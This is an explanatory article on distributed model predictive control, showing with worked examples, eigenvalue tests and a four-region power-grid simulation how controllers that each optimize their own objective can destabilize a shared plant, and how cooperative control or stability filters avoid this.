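# How AI agents that each optimize their own goal can destabilize a system they share

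## Feedback, predictive controllers and equilibrium

When several agents act on one system and each pursues its own goal, all of them can end up worse off than if they had pursued a common goal. An agent is anything that repeatedly observes a system and chooses actions toward a goal, such as a thermostat, a trading program or a controller in a chemical plant. The shared system can be any system whose state depends on what several agents do, such as a plant, a power network, a market or a computing service. AI agents, which are built on AI models, now act on many such systems. Control engineers met the problem earlier in distributed model predictive control, a branch of their field in which several optimizing controllers each run one part of a large installation. Their version of the problem allows exact answers.

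The central finding of *Coordinating Multiple Optimization-Based Controllers* (Rawlings and Stewart, 2007) is that a plant that is stable on its own can become unstable when each part has its own capable controller. This happened in simulations of ordinary chemical equipment, including a distillation column, even though every controller had an accurate model of its own part and of how the others' actions affected it, and the controllers exchanged plans before acting. Since missing information could not explain the instability, Rawlings and Stewart attribute it to competition between the controllers.

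### State, feedback and stability

The state of a system is the set of numbers that, together with the future inputs, determines how the system will develop. For a heated tank, these might be the temperature and the liquid level. Inputs are the quantities a controller can set, such as a valve opening, and outputs are the quantities it can measure. Under feedback, the input depends on the measured output, so the controller and the plant (the system being controlled) act on each other. Together they form a closed loop, which needs its own analysis because it can behave badly even when the plant is well-behaved and the controller is sensible.

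The simplest case has one number. Let x be the deviation from the intended value and x⁺ the deviation at the next sampling moment, and suppose that

x⁺ = a·x.

After k steps, the deviation is aᵏ times its initial value. With a = 0.9, about 35 percent of it remains after ten steps. With a = 1.1, it has grown to about 2.6 times its initial size after ten steps, and with a = −1.1 it grows just as fast but changes sign at every step. The system is stable, meaning that it returns toward the intended state after a small disturbance, exactly when |a| is below 1. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Signals and Systems* describe a similar condition for an audio system whose loudspeaker feeds back into its microphone, which is stable only if the combined gain around the loop is below one and howls otherwise.

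A controller changes a, the factor that multiplies the deviation at each step. Suppose the plant obeys x⁺ = 0.9x + u, where x is the deviation and u is the control input, and the controller sets u = −K·x, where the gain K is how strongly it responds. The closed loop is then x⁺ = (0.9 − K)·x. With a gain of 0.75, only 0.15 of the deviation remains after one step. With a gain of 2, the factor is −1.1, so the deviation changes sign and grows by 10% at each step, even though the controller always pushes in the right direction and the plant would have settled without it.

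Real plants have many state variables, so a matrix A replaces the number a. An eigenvalue of A is the factor by which the matrix stretches or shrinks the state along a particular direction, and the system is stable when every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1. (Complex eigenvalues correspond to oscillations, and the same limit applies to their magnitude.) For example, two variables might each keep 0.8 of their own deviation per step and pick up 0.3 of the other's. Either deviation would die away on its own, but if both start at 1, they grow to 1.1 after one step and 1.21 after two. The eigenvalues are 1.1, for the direction in which the variables move together, and 0.5, for the direction in which they move in opposite ways. The influence of one variable on another is called coupling, and here it causes all of the instability, so checking each variable separately would not reveal the problem.

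### How a predictive controller chooses

Model predictive control, or MPC, replaces the fixed rule u = −K·x with an optimization that the controller repeats at every sampling moment. The controller first measures or estimates the current state. Using a model of the plant, it forecasts what would happen over the next N steps, called the horizon, under any given sequence of inputs. It then searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost, typically

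V = Σ [q·x(k)² + r·u(k)²] + p·x(N)²,

where the sum runs over the steps k = 0 to N − 1. The weight q penalizes deviations, r penalizes effort, and p stands in for whatever happens after the horizon ends. The controller applies only the first input of the sequence. At the next sampling moment it measures again and solves the whole problem afresh, so that disturbances and errors in the model get corrected before they accumulate.

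For the plant above with a horizon of one step, p = 1 and r = 0.2, the controller minimizes (0.9x + u)² + 0.2u². Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −0.75x, which is the good gain from before. In a case this small, the optimization only reproduces a fixed rule. It is more useful on larger problems with limits, such as a valve that cannot open beyond 100 percent or a reactor that must not exceed a safe temperature. MPC includes these limits in the optimization, and the petrochemical industry adopted it widely for plants with many interacting variables.

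With a short horizon and a badly chosen end-of-horizon term p, a single controller with a perfect model can destabilize a stable plant, because inputs that score well within the horizon cause problems just beyond it. Engineers know how to choose p so that a single controller running the whole plant keeps it stable. If the same plant, with the same weights, becomes unstable when several controllers share the control, then dividing the control caused the instability.

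MPC also suits divided control because every controller already has a forecast of its own future actions, which it can send to its neighbours. One question in Venkat's doctoral dissertation, *Distributed Model Predictive Control* (2006), was whether sharing these forecasts is enough to make the whole plant run well. Venkat remarked that intuition suggests the extra information should help.

### Why large plants have many controllers

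A single controller for the whole system would avoid this difficulty, but industry does not simply build one, partly because of the computation required. In standard algorithms, the amount of arithmetic grows roughly with the cube of the number of inputs, so doubling the inputs means about eight times the work, all of which must be finished before the next sample. In *Partitioning techniques for non-centralized predictive control*, Riccardi, Laurenti and De Schutter (2025) give geographic spread as another reason for systems such as power grids, water networks, railways and satellite constellations.

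Control is still divided among local controllers even though computers have become faster. Pannocchia, in the encyclopedia entry *Distributed Model Predictive Control*, notes that organizational reasons often call for smaller local controllers even where there is enough computing power for a larger one. Venkat calls the main hurdles organizational rather than computational. Someone has to collect the data for a plantwide model and keep the model valid for years. Operators want to take one unit offline for repair without shutting down control of the rest. Many plants already run local predictive controllers, and their staff don't want to start again. In some networks, different companies own different parts. In 2006, Venkat knew of no centralized predictive controller running on any large networked system.

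None of these reasons is specific to chemistry. The last one, separate ownership, is the hardest to remove through engineering, because faster processors don't affect it.

Dividing a plant also means deciding where the boundaries go. Riccardi and colleagues survey partitioning methods and point out that finding the best partition is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. If a boundary separates two tightly coupled units, two controllers have to handle between them an interaction that one controller could have calculated internally.

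### Four ways to divide the decisions

Suppose each part i of the plant has its own cost Vᵢ, and the cost of the whole is a weighted sum of these, with positive weights that the designer chooses. Researchers distinguish four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What each agent knows | What it minimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | How its own inputs affect its own part | Its own cost |
| Noncooperative | How everyone's inputs affect its own part, and the others' current plans | Its own cost |
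| Cooperative | How everyone's inputs affect the whole plant, and the others' current plans | The weighted cost of the whole |
| Centralized | Everything; a single controller sets all inputs | The weighted cost of the whole |

Rawlings and Stewart call the noncooperative arrangement "communication-based" control, which is a little misleading because cooperative controllers communicate at least as much. Other designs include hierarchical schemes, which put a coordinator above the local controllers, and coalitional schemes, in which the controllers form groups.

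Decentralized control needs the fewest resources of the four. Riccardi and colleagues observe that controllers that share no information preserve privacy and security and are unaffected by broken communication links. Local feedback absorbs the neighbours' influence like any other disturbance when coupling is weak, but the results can be very bad when it is strong. For example, three controllers might add their inputs to the earlier plant x⁺ = 0.9x + u, each computing the optimal u = −0.75x as though it were alone. The combined gain is 2.25, so x⁺ = −1.35x, and the previously stable plant becomes unstable even though each controller has solved its own problem correctly. A deviation of 1 becomes −1.35, then 1.82, then −2.46.

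Here the problem does come from missing knowledge. If each controller allowed for the other two and they reached mutually consistent plans, each would apply about −0.28x, and only about 6 percent of the deviation would remain after the first step. But communication does not always solve the problem. In *Cooperative distributed model predictive control*, Stewart, Venkat and colleagues warn that when interactions are strong, noncooperative control, in which controllers share information but pursue their own objectives, can destabilize a plant and even perform worse than decentralized control.

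Moving from noncooperative to cooperative control requires few changes. Each agent still chooses only its own inputs and solves an optimization of the same form, so a program written for one arrangement can run the other. Cooperative controllers need somewhat more information about one another's states and models. The main change is to the objective, which allowed Stewart and colleagues to prove that the plant remains stable.

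### Nash equilibrium and Pareto optimum

Noncooperative controllers usually reach their plans by best-response iteration. Each computes its best plan given the others' latest plans, they exchange the results, and they compute again. If the process settles, it settles at a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans from which no agent can gain by changing its own plan alone. Every agent might still be better off if several changed their plans together.

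A set of plans is Pareto optimal if no change to it can help one agent without hurting another. A centralized controller that minimizes a weighted sum of the agents' objectives always finds such a set, because any change that helped one agent and hurt none would lower the sum further.

The two can lie far apart even in a tiny example. Let two agents choose numbers u₁ and u₂, and let agent i pay

(uᵢ − 1)² + 2uⱼ,

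where j is the other agent. One might think of uᵢ as how hard a unit runs: each unit's own ideal is 1, and each unit's running imposes a cost on its neighbour. Agent i has no control over the term 2uⱼ, so its best reply is uᵢ = 1 whatever the other does. The possible outcomes for the choices 0 and 1 are these.

| Choices (u₁, u₂) | Agent 1 pays | Agent 2 pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
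| (1, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The Nash equilibrium is (1, 1), where each agent's cost is 2. At (0, 0) each agent's cost would be 1, which gives the lowest equally weighted total over all real values of u₁ and u₂. But neither agent will stay at 0 if it optimizes only its own objective, because moving to 1 while the other stays at 0 reduces its cost from 1 to 0. More information would not change this, since each agent's best reply is still 1 even though both already know both cost functions and can read each other's plans.

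A Pareto optimum can still be unfair. If the designer counts agent 1's cost twice as heavily as agent 2's, the minimum of the weighted sum moves to u₁ = 0.5 and u₂ = −1, which is also a Pareto optimum. Agent 1's cost is then −1.75, a net benefit, while agent 2's is 5, compared with 2 at the Nash equilibrium. Shifting costs between units in this way may be harmless within one company. Separate owners, however, must agree on the weights before they can minimize a common cost, and an owner whose agent does better under competition has good reason to refuse.

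In this example, neither agent's best reply depends on the other's choice, so the iteration reaches the poor outcome (1, 1) in one round and stays there. An outcome can therefore be poor without being unstable, and an operator who watched only for oscillations would miss the problem.

Conversely, agents can move away from an equilibrium that is ideal for both. Suppose agent i instead minimizes (uᵢ − 1.5uⱼ)², so each wants its input to be 1.5 times the other's. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), where both objectives are zero, their lowest possible value. But if both start at 1, their best replies are 1.5, then 2.25, then 3.375. Each round multiplies the plans by 1.5. By the same test as for the scalar system, the plans move away from the equilibrium because this factor exceeds 1. If the equipment limits each input to 10, both agents end up at 10, where each objective equals 25.

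Rawlings and Stewart show the same range of behaviour in a model with two subsystems, one input each and a horizon of one step. With one choice of cost functions, the exchange of plans settles near the Pareto optimum, and noncooperative control probably works well. With a second choice, it settles far from the optimum. In a third case, the equilibrium is close to the optimum, but the plans move away from that equilibrium until they hit the input limits.

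Predictive controllers that share a plant can fail in two ways. They exchange plans within each sampling interval, and if the plans never settle, the controllers have no consistent actions to apply. Even if the plans reach a Nash equilibrium in every interval, applying the first action from each plan can push the plant further from its target at every step.

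## Two controllers with two coupled outputs

Two controllers are enough to produce both failures. Suppose that controller 1 sets the input u₁ to keep the output y₁ at its target, and controller 2 sets u₂ to keep y₂ at its target. Each input also affects the other controller's output. For example, u₁ and u₂ might be the heater settings in two adjoining rooms, and y₁ and y₂ the room temperatures. In the worked examples below, each controller receives the other's plan and has an exact model of how both inputs affect its own output, so modelling errors cannot explain any poor results.

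### From best replies to two matrices

A plan is a list of N future inputs, and in this subsection u₁ and u₂ stand for whole plans. Controller 1 minimizes a quadratic cost that penalizes deviations of y₁ and its own effort. It treats the other controller's plan as a disturbance that it knows in advance. Because the model is linear and the cost quadratic, setting the derivative to zero gives a linear rule:

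best u₁ = K₁·x₁ + L₁·u₂.

Here x₁ is the current state of the part of the plant that determines y₁. The matrix K₁ gives controller 1's response to that state, and L₁ gives its response to controller 2's plan. A decentralized controller has only the K₁ term. Controller 2 follows the same kind of rule, with K₂ and L₂.

Both controllers calculate at the same time, so by the time controller 1 has found its best reply to u₂, controller 2 has already revised u₂. To reduce overshooting, each moves only a fraction w of the way from its old plan toward the new best one, which engineers call damping:

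u₁ᵖ⁺¹ = w₁·(K₁x₁ + L₁u₂ᵖ) + (1 − w₁)·u₁ᵖ,

where p counts the rounds of exchange. In the usual version the two fractions add up to 1, so each controller might move halfway. Stacking the two plans into one vector u, and the two current states into x(0), gives

uᵖ⁺¹ = K̄·x(0) + L·uᵖ.

The matrix K̄ contains w₁K₁ and w₂K₂. The diagonal blocks of L contain 1 − w₁ and 1 − w₂, the share of its old plan that each controller keeps, and the other two blocks contain the damped replies w₁L₁ and w₂L₂. The measured state x(0) stays the same throughout the exchange, so only L determines whether the plans settle. Each round multiplies the plans' difference from the fixed point by L, just as each time step multiplied the deviation x by a in the scalar example. The plans settle from every starting point if and only if all eigenvalues of L have magnitude below 1.

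At a fixed point, each plan is the best reply to the other, so the fixed point is a Nash equilibrium. Its position does not depend on w₁ and w₂. Damping affects whether and how fast the controllers reach the equilibrium, but not how good it is.

Once the plans have settled, each controller applies the first input from its plan. These first inputs depend linearly on the state, so they can be written as −Kx for some matrix K. If the plant obeys x⁺ = Ax + Bu, where u now means the inputs that the controllers actually apply, the closed loop is

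x⁺ = (A − BK)x.

Deviations die out exactly when all eigenvalues of A − BK have magnitude below 1.

Passing the first test does not guarantee passing the second, because L describes the exchange of plans within one sampling interval, while A − BK describes the plant from one interval to the next.

Both matrices depend on the models, the objective weights and the horizon in ways that are hard to predict, so an engineer who retunes one controller has to recalculate both sets of eigenvalues. A single predictive controller with a suitable end-of-horizon term keeps an accurately modelled plant stable whatever the other weights are, so retuning those weights does not require a new stability check.

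### A plant small enough to solve by hand

A plant with two states shows how the tests can disagree. Let

x₁⁺ = 0.9x₁ + u₁ + c·u₂,
x₂⁺ = 0.9x₂ + u₂ + c·u₁,

where c is the strength of the coupling. Without control, every deviation shrinks by 10 percent per step. Each controller looks one step ahead and minimizes (xᵢ⁺)² + uᵢ², so controller 1's best reply is

u₁ = −(0.9x₁ + c·u₂)/2.

The table shows the results for three values of c. In each case, both controllers move halfway in each round, and the plant starts at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the hardest kind of deviation for this pair to correct.

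| Coupling c | Largest eigenvalue of L | Equilibrium inputs (u₁, u₂) | Next state (x₁, x₂) at equilibrium | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | (−0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, −0.6) | Plans settle and deviations shrink |
| 1.5 | 0.875 | (−1.8, 1.8) | (1.8, −1.8) | Plans settle but deviations grow |
| 4 | 1.5 | (0.45, −0.45) | (−0.45, 0.45) | Plans never settle |

With c = 1.5, each input affects the other controller's state more than its own. Controller 1 lowers u₁ to bring x₁ down, which also pushes x₂ further below zero. Controller 2 raises u₂ in response, which pushes x₁ up again. The inputs settle at u₁ = −1.8 and u₂ = 1.8, where neither controller can do better by changing only its own input. The deviation then grows from 1 to 1.8, 3.24 and 5.83 in three steps, even though the plant would have returned to zero without any control.

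This equilibrium also gives each controller a cost of 6.48, compared with 0.81 if both had done nothing. A central controller minimizing the sum of the two costs would move each input in the opposite direction, to 0.36 and −0.36, and each cost would be 0.648, a tenth of the equilibrium cost.

With c = 4, the equilibrium would cut the deviation by more than half in one step, but exchanging plans moves the controllers away from it. If both plans start at zero, u₁ goes to −0.225, then −0.56, then −1.07, although its equilibrium value is +0.45. Stronger damping does not prevent this, because if both controllers move a fraction w of the way, each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by 1 + w, which exceeds 1 for any positive w.

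### When the other controller's input acts faster

In real equipment, inputs take time to act, and some act faster than others. Suppose that in one plant, raising u₁ by one unit eventually raises y₁ by 1 and lowers y₂ by 0.5, while raising u₂ by one unit eventually raises y₁ by 0.5 and y₂ by 1.5. In the long run, each input mainly affects the output that its own controller regulates. The controllers take a sample every 0.2 time units, plan 30 samples ahead and move halfway in each round. They weight effort a hundredth as much as output deviations, so they will make large moves when that reduces the deviations. L is a 60-by-60 matrix because each of the two plans contains 30 inputs.

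The largest eigenvalues of L have magnitude 1.11, so the exchange diverges. The distance from the equilibrium eventually grows by 11 percent per round, or nearly threefold in ten rounds.

This can't be predicted from the long-run effects alone, because it depends on how quickly each output responds to each input. The output y₁ responds to u₂ more than four times as fast as to u₁, and y₂ responds to u₁ three times as fast as to u₂. Each controller therefore has to counter a fast disturbance with a slow input, which requires large swings. These swings quickly affect the other output, so the other controller has to make large swings too. For example, if the inputs oscillate about once every two time units, a swing of size 1 in u₁ moves y₁ by only about 0.11, while the same swing in u₂ moves it by about 0.41. At that speed, controller 2 affects y₁ more than three times as strongly as controller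 1 does, although its long-run effect is half as strong.

If the controllers exchange outputs, so that controller 1 regulates y₂ and controller 2 regulates y₁, the plans settle but the deviations grow, as in the small plant with c = 1.5. The plans settle because each controller has the faster input for its output, which reduces the largest eigenvalue of L to 0.63. The deviations grow because each controller's input has only a third or a half as much long-run effect on its output as the other controller's input has. The largest eigenvalues of A − BK now have magnitude 1.03, so the deviation eventually grows by about 3 percent per sample and doubles in about 23 samples.

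Neither assignment works for this plant, but a plant with slower cross-effects is easy to control. If both cross-effects are four times slower but have the same long-run effects, the largest eigenvalue under the original assignment falls to 0.61 for L and 0.88 for A − BK.

| Plant and assignment | Largest eigenvalue of L (magnitude) | Largest eigenvalue of A − BK (magnitude) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
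| Fast cross-effects, original assignment | 1.11 | No settled plans to apply | Plans diverge |
| Fast cross-effects, outputs exchanged | 0.63 | 1.03 | Plans settle, plant unstable |
| Slow cross-effects, original assignment | 0.61 | 0.88 | Plans settle, plant stable |

In all three cases, each controller knows exactly how the other's plan will affect its output. The cases differ only in the speeds and the assignment. Noncooperative control works here when coupling is weak, both in the long run and over short periods. This is a modest advantage, since decentralized control also works when coupling is weak.

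### Assigning inputs to outputs

Engineers call the choice of which input controls which output pairing. Its effect is easiest to see in a problem without any dynamics. Predictive controllers often begin by calculating constant inputs that would hold the outputs at their targets. Suppose that

y₁ = −0.5u₁ + u₂,
y₂ = 2u₁ + u₂,

and that both targets are 1. The inputs u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1 meet both targets exactly, so the controllers have no conflict over where to end up.

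Controller 1's target is y₁ = 1, so its best reply to u₂ is u₁ = 2u₂ − 2. Controller 2's target is y₂ = 1, so its best reply to u₁ is u₂ = 1 − 2u₁. If each controller at first treats the other's input as zero, they start at u₁ = −2 and u₂ = 1. The best replies to these values are u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 5. Each controller moves halfway to its best reply, which gives u₁ = −1 and u₂ = 3. The best replies are then u₁ = 4 and u₂ = 3, and moving halfway again gives u₁ = 1.5 and u₂ = 3.

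| Round | u₁ | u₂ | y₁ | y₂ | Distance of the inputs from the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 6 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 0.5 | −0.875 | 6 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 0.875 | −2 | −2.44 | −0.25 | 3.13 |

The inputs spiral away from the solution. The matrix L has rows (0.5, 1) and (−1, 0.5), so its eigenvalues are 0.5 ± i, with magnitude √1.25, or about 1.118. Their distance from the solution grows by this factor every round and reaches about 6.1 after ten rounds.

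Now let the controllers swap outputs. Controller 1 looks after the output 2u₁ + u₂, and its best reply is u₁ = (1 − u₂)/2. Controller 2 looks after −0.5u₁ + u₂, and its best reply is u₂ = 1 + 0.5u₁. If each again starts by ignoring the other, the inputs go from (0.5, 1) to (0.25, 1.125) and then to about (0.09, 1.125). The distance from the solution now shrinks by a factor of 0.559 per round. The equations and the targets are the same as before, but controller 1 is now responsible for the output that its input affects four times as strongly. (If both controllers minimized the errors in both outputs, the exchange would converge with either pairing.)

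Different step sizes would also help here. If controller 1 moved 20 percent of the way and controller 2 moved 80 percent, L would have eigenvalues of magnitude 0.894, and the inputs would spiral inward even with the original pairing. Damping can stop plans from circling outward but not from moving directly away from the equilibrium, as they did in the small plant with c = 4.

A standard measure of pairing uses the same four coefficients. If gᵢⱼ is the effect of input j on output i, the relative gain for pairing u₁ with y₁ and u₂ with y₂ is

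λ = 1 / (1 − g₁₂g₂₁ / (g₁₁g₂₂)).

The textbook *Introduction to Multivariable Control* explains λ as the effect of u₁ on y₁ when u₂ stays constant, divided by the same effect when the other controller keeps y₂ at its target. A value near 1 means the other controller barely changes the effect of u₁ on y₁. In the example, λ is 0.2 for the original pairing and 0.8 after the swap.

In a static problem with two controllers, one of the two pairings almost always works. The exchange converges when the fraction g₁₂g₂₁/(g₁₁g₂₂) is between −1 and 1, and swapping the outputs inverts this fraction, here from −4 to −0.25. When the plant has dynamics, a working pairing is no longer guaranteed, as the plant with fast cross-effects showed. *Introduction to Multivariable Control* therefore recommends pairings whose relative gains are close to 1 at the speeds at which the controllers act, not just in the long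 run. For the plant with fast cross-effects and the original assignment, the relative gain λ is 0.86 in the long run, which is close to 1, but about −0.3 (leaving out a small imaginary part) for oscillations that repeat every two time units.

Physical or operating constraints can prevent engineers from choosing the best pairing. To test a bad pairing, Venkat simulated a distillation column in which two controllers regulated the temperatures of tray 21 and tray 7. One controller set the reflux, the flow of condensed liquid back into the column, and the other set the boil-up, the flow of vapour from the bottom. The relative gains favoured using reflux for tray 21 and boil-up for tray 7, but Venkat deliberately reversed the pairing. The controllers only had to lower one temperature by 1 °C and raise the other by 1 °C. Under noncooperative control, both inputs reached their limits and the column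 became unstable, while a centralized controller brought both trays to their new temperatures.

Venkat chose the bad pairing on purpose, so this simulation shows that such failures can happen in ordinary equipment, but not how often they do. Rawlings and Stewart wrote that instability was rather easy to produce in small, typical chemical examples. They also expected very strong interaction to be unusual in large chemical plants, where material mostly flows from one unit to the next and recycling adds only some coupling from later units back to earlier ones.

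The comparison also includes a case in which noncooperative control was stable but performed poorly. In a mathematical example with a plant that is unstable without control, the cost was 3.53 under noncooperative control and 1.78 under centralized control. Decentralized control also had a cost of 3.53, so exchanging plans had barely reduced the cost, if at all.

### Equilibria that exist but cannot be reached

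When an exchange diverges, Rawlings and Stewart call the Nash equilibrium unstable. This is more precise than saying, as some writers on control do, that the game has no Nash equilibrium if L has an eigenvalue of magnitude 1 or more. In the target calculation above, the inputs (0, 1) were a Nash equilibrium even with the pairing that drove the controllers away from them. Controllers that started exactly there would have had no reason to move.

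In these linear problems without input limits, an equilibrium can be missing only if L has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. The small plant has this eigenvalue at c = 2. For the starting state in the table, the equilibrium condition for controller 1 then becomes u₁ = u₁ − 0.45, which no number satisfies. An equilibrium exists on either side of c = 2.

If an equilibrium exists, another method may find it even when the controllers' exchange does not. For example, a central program could solve the equations directly and send each controller its part of the solution. For the small plant with c = 4, this would give a stable closed loop. But if the controllers then resumed their exchange, any error in one plan would grow by half each round.

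The three cases that Rawlings and Stewart drew for two subsystems also appear in Venkat's dissertation. Venkat points out that all three have an equilibrium. In the case with the poor equilibrium, the plans start close to the Pareto optimum and the exchange moves them away from it, so stopping early would have given a better result. In the case where the plans move away from a good equilibrium, they reach the input limits by the fourth round and stay there.

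Input limits can make such a failure look like agreement. If the inputs of the small plant with c = 4 must stay between −5 and 5, an exchange that starts from plans of zero ends at u₁ = −5 and u₂ = 5. Each input is the best permitted reply to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium under these limits. Applying these inputs would change the deviations from 1 and −1 to 15.9 and −15.9.

Without such a resting point, the plans may keep oscillating. *Stability and optimality of distributed model predictive control* (Venkat, Rawlings and Wright, 2005) reports a simulation of a plant with seven inputs and seven outputs, divided between two controllers. After the targets for two of the outputs changed, the controllers exchanged plans 100 times per sampling interval without settling. Applying the latest plans made the plant unstable, whereas a centralized controller brought it to its targets.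 The objective value of the noncooperative plans kept oscillating with no sign of dying down, so more exchanges on a faster computer would probably not have helped.

### Conditions and corrections that ensure stability

Researchers are still working on the instability that remains after the plans have settled. *Stability Filters for Receding-Horizon Games* (Tatarenko and Bemporad, 2026) explains why the usual proof of stability fails. For a single predictive controller with a suitable end-of-horizon term, the optimal cost falls at every step, which forces the plant toward its target. Controllers with separate costs generally have no single cost that must fall in this way, except in potential games, where one common function reflects every player's gains and losses.

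Earlier work found sufficient conditions for stability, including a matrix inequality that an engineer can check for certain games with stable linear plants. A failed check provides no remedy, and the loop might still be stable. Other methods add end-of-horizon costs or constraints, which change the individual agents' objectives or options.

Tatarenko and Bemporad propose a filter that corrects the agents' joint action without changing their objectives. At each step, the agents calculate their equilibrium, and the filter checks whether it would reduce a quadratic measure of the plant's distance from its resting state by at least a chosen percentage. If it would, the filter leaves the equilibrium inputs unchanged. Otherwise, it replaces the agents' plans with the closest permitted plans that achieve the required reduction. Tatarenko and Bemporad proved that such plans always exist under their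 assumptions and that the corrected loop is stable from every starting state.

In the small plant with c = 1.5, a natural measure is x₁² + x₂², which falls by 19 percent per step without control inputs. If the filter requires the same reduction, its best available correction is to stop both controllers from acting by replacing the inputs −1.8 and 1.8 with zeros. Every deviation of this kind then shrinks by 10 percent per step instead of growing by 80 percent.

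The corrected inputs are no longer a Nash equilibrium, because controller 1 could halve its cost from 0.81 to 0.405 by changing its own input from 0 to −0.45. The possible reduction shrinks as the plant settles, and after ten steps it is about an eighth of what it was. Tatarenko and Bemporad proved that it shrinks exponentially in general.

The proof assumes that the plant is stable without control, that the inputs have limits and that the game is strongly monotone. Strong monotonicity means, roughly, that each agent's own choices affect its incentives more than the other agents' choices do. The small plant meets this condition only when c is below 2, so the result covers c = 1.5 but not c = 4, where the exchange of plans diverges. Because the filter corrects both inputs together, either someone must have authority over both controllers or their owners must agree to accept corrections that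 each could do better by ignoring.

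## Four power regions joined by transmission lines

Large power networks already divide control among separate owners. Each region's operator balances generation and demand within its borders, and transmission lines called tie lines carry power between regions. In *Distributed MPC Strategies With Application to Power System Automatic Generation Control*, Venkat, Hiskens and colleagues (2008) simulated a network of four regions, each with its own predictive controller. The network became unstable under noncooperative control, in which each controller optimized only its own region's objective.

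### How regions balance power today

Generators in an alternating-current network turn in step, and their speed sets the network's frequency, normally 50 or 60 hertz (Hz). When demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency falls everywhere. Within seconds, a governor on each generator reacts to the lower frequency by letting in more steam or water. This stops the fall but leaves the frequency below its target. It also causes unscheduled flows over the tie lines, because generators in every region respond, wherever the shortage is.

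Automatic generation control, or AGC, corrects both errors over tens of seconds to minutes. Each region calculates its area control error,

ACE = (net exports − scheduled exports) + b·(frequency − target frequency),

and gradually changes its generators' set-points until this error is zero. The operator chooses the coefficient b, ideally to match how strongly the region's own generators and loads respond to frequency.

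Suppose two regions each respond with 1,000 megawatts (MW) per hertz, and demand in region 1 rises by 100 MW. The frequency falls by 0.05 Hz, and each region covers 50 MW of the shortage, so region 2 exports 50 MW more than scheduled. With b = 1,000 in both regions, the error is −50 − 50 = −100 MW in region 1 and 50 − 50 = 0 in region 2. Region 1 raises its generation by the full 100 MW, and region 2 correctly does nothing further.

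This is decentralized control, and it works partly because the error signal removes most of the coupling. If region 1 used b = 1,200 and region 2 used b = 900, the errors would be −110 and +5 MW, so region 2 would start to reduce its generation during a shortage. Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems*, simulated two regions with the same proportional mistakes, and both errors still went slowly to zero. They explain that the network is stable for any positive values of b, provided AGC acts slowly enough compared with the governors. Traditional AGC has a time constant of around 100 seconds.

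Predictive controllers could correct errors faster and plan around the generators' limits. But faster corrections in one region reach its neighbours before the network has settled.

### From one region's correction to the next region's disturbance

The simulated network is a chain, with tie lines between regions 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. Two equations describe how a disturbance travels along it. For region 2,

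M₂·dω₂/dt = generation − demand − exports − D₂·ω₂,

where every quantity is a deviation from normal, ω₂ is the frequency deviation, M₂ measures the inertia of the region's generators and D₂ is the natural damping. The flow from region 2 to region 3 changes at the rate

T₂₃·(ω₂ − ω₃),

so it keeps growing for as long as region 2 runs faster than region 3.

*Distributed MPC Strategies with Application to Power System Automatic Generation Control* (Venkat, Hiskens and colleagues, 2006), a technical report on the same work, lists M₂ = 40, M₃ = 35 and T₂₃ = 1.5. Suppose that region 2 suddenly generates 0.1 units more than it needs. Counting only the inertia of these two regions and the line between them, about 40% of the surplus is flowing into region 3 after five seconds. Region 3 cannot counter this quickly, because a change in its set-point must pass through a governor with a time constant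 of 15 seconds and a turbine with one of 20 seconds. At constant frequency, only about 3% of the requested change in power has arrived after five seconds, and about a third after twenty.

Because the controllers exchange plans, region 3's controller can start to act before the surplus arrives. However, reducing generation quickly with a slow turbine requires cutting the set-point far below its final value and then raising it again. The reduction in generation draws more power out of region 2 and lowers the frequency there, which can lead region 2's controller to raise its set-point again.

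Nothing in the objectives directly discourages this. Each region's objective penalizes deviations in its own frequency, and those of regions 2, 3 and 4 also penalize deviations in the flow on the line from the preceding region. The flow between regions 2 and 3 therefore appears only in region 3's objective. Region 2's controller can disturb that flow without being penalized, except through later effects on its own frequency and on the flow on its line to region 1.

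### Set-points that switch between their limits

In the main test, demand rose by 25% in region 2 and fell by 25% in region 3 at the same moment. The controllers updated the set-points every second and planned 20 steps ahead. To restore the frequency and the scheduled flows, region 2's set-point had to reach +0.25 and region 3's −0.25, both well inside the permitted range of −0.5 to 0.5.

Under noncooperative control, both regions' set-points instead switched repeatedly between the two limits. Centralized control brought the same network back to its targets. Venkat and colleagues define noncooperative control as applying the plans that the exchange settles on, so the instability came from those plans, not from a failure to settle.

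The limits keep the swings from growing forever, because the network is stable when the set-points don't move, and set-points that stay within limits can cause only bounded deviations. The one-variable plant x⁺ = 0.9x + u behaves similarly with the gain of 2, which makes it unstable. If u has to stay between −1 and 1, x ends up alternating between about 0.53 and −0.53 while u jumps from one limit to the other. Tighter limits would make these swings smaller but not end them.

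During such an oscillation, the generators use their whole permitted range in alternating directions, leaving little or none of it to respond to a new disturbance. The problem can look less serious than it is because the oscillation doesn't grow without bound.

The same four controllers stabilized the network under cooperative control, in which they minimized a common cost. With one round of optimizing and exchanging plans per sampling interval, the cost was within 26% of the cost under centralized control. With five rounds, it was within 4%. The controllers can safely stop early because no round raises the common cost.

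Venkat and colleagues also raised the inertia of region 4 from 10 to 40, which made the network unstable without control. An extended version of the cooperative controller stabilized it after demand changes of 15%. Its performance was within 13% of the centralized benchmark after one iteration and within 1.5% after five.

The cooperative design's end-of-horizon term comes from a calculation for the whole network, which someone has to repeat whenever a region changes its model or objective. If the regions had separate owners, those owners would have to share their models for this calculation.

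### Two regions and a device that redirects power

In a network of two regions, region 1's controller regulated its own frequency and region 2's controller regulated the flow between them. When demand in region 2 rose by 25%, noncooperative control was stable, but its control cost was nearly 18% higher than that of cooperative control with a single iteration. Cooperative control with a single iteration was almost indistinguishable from centralized control.

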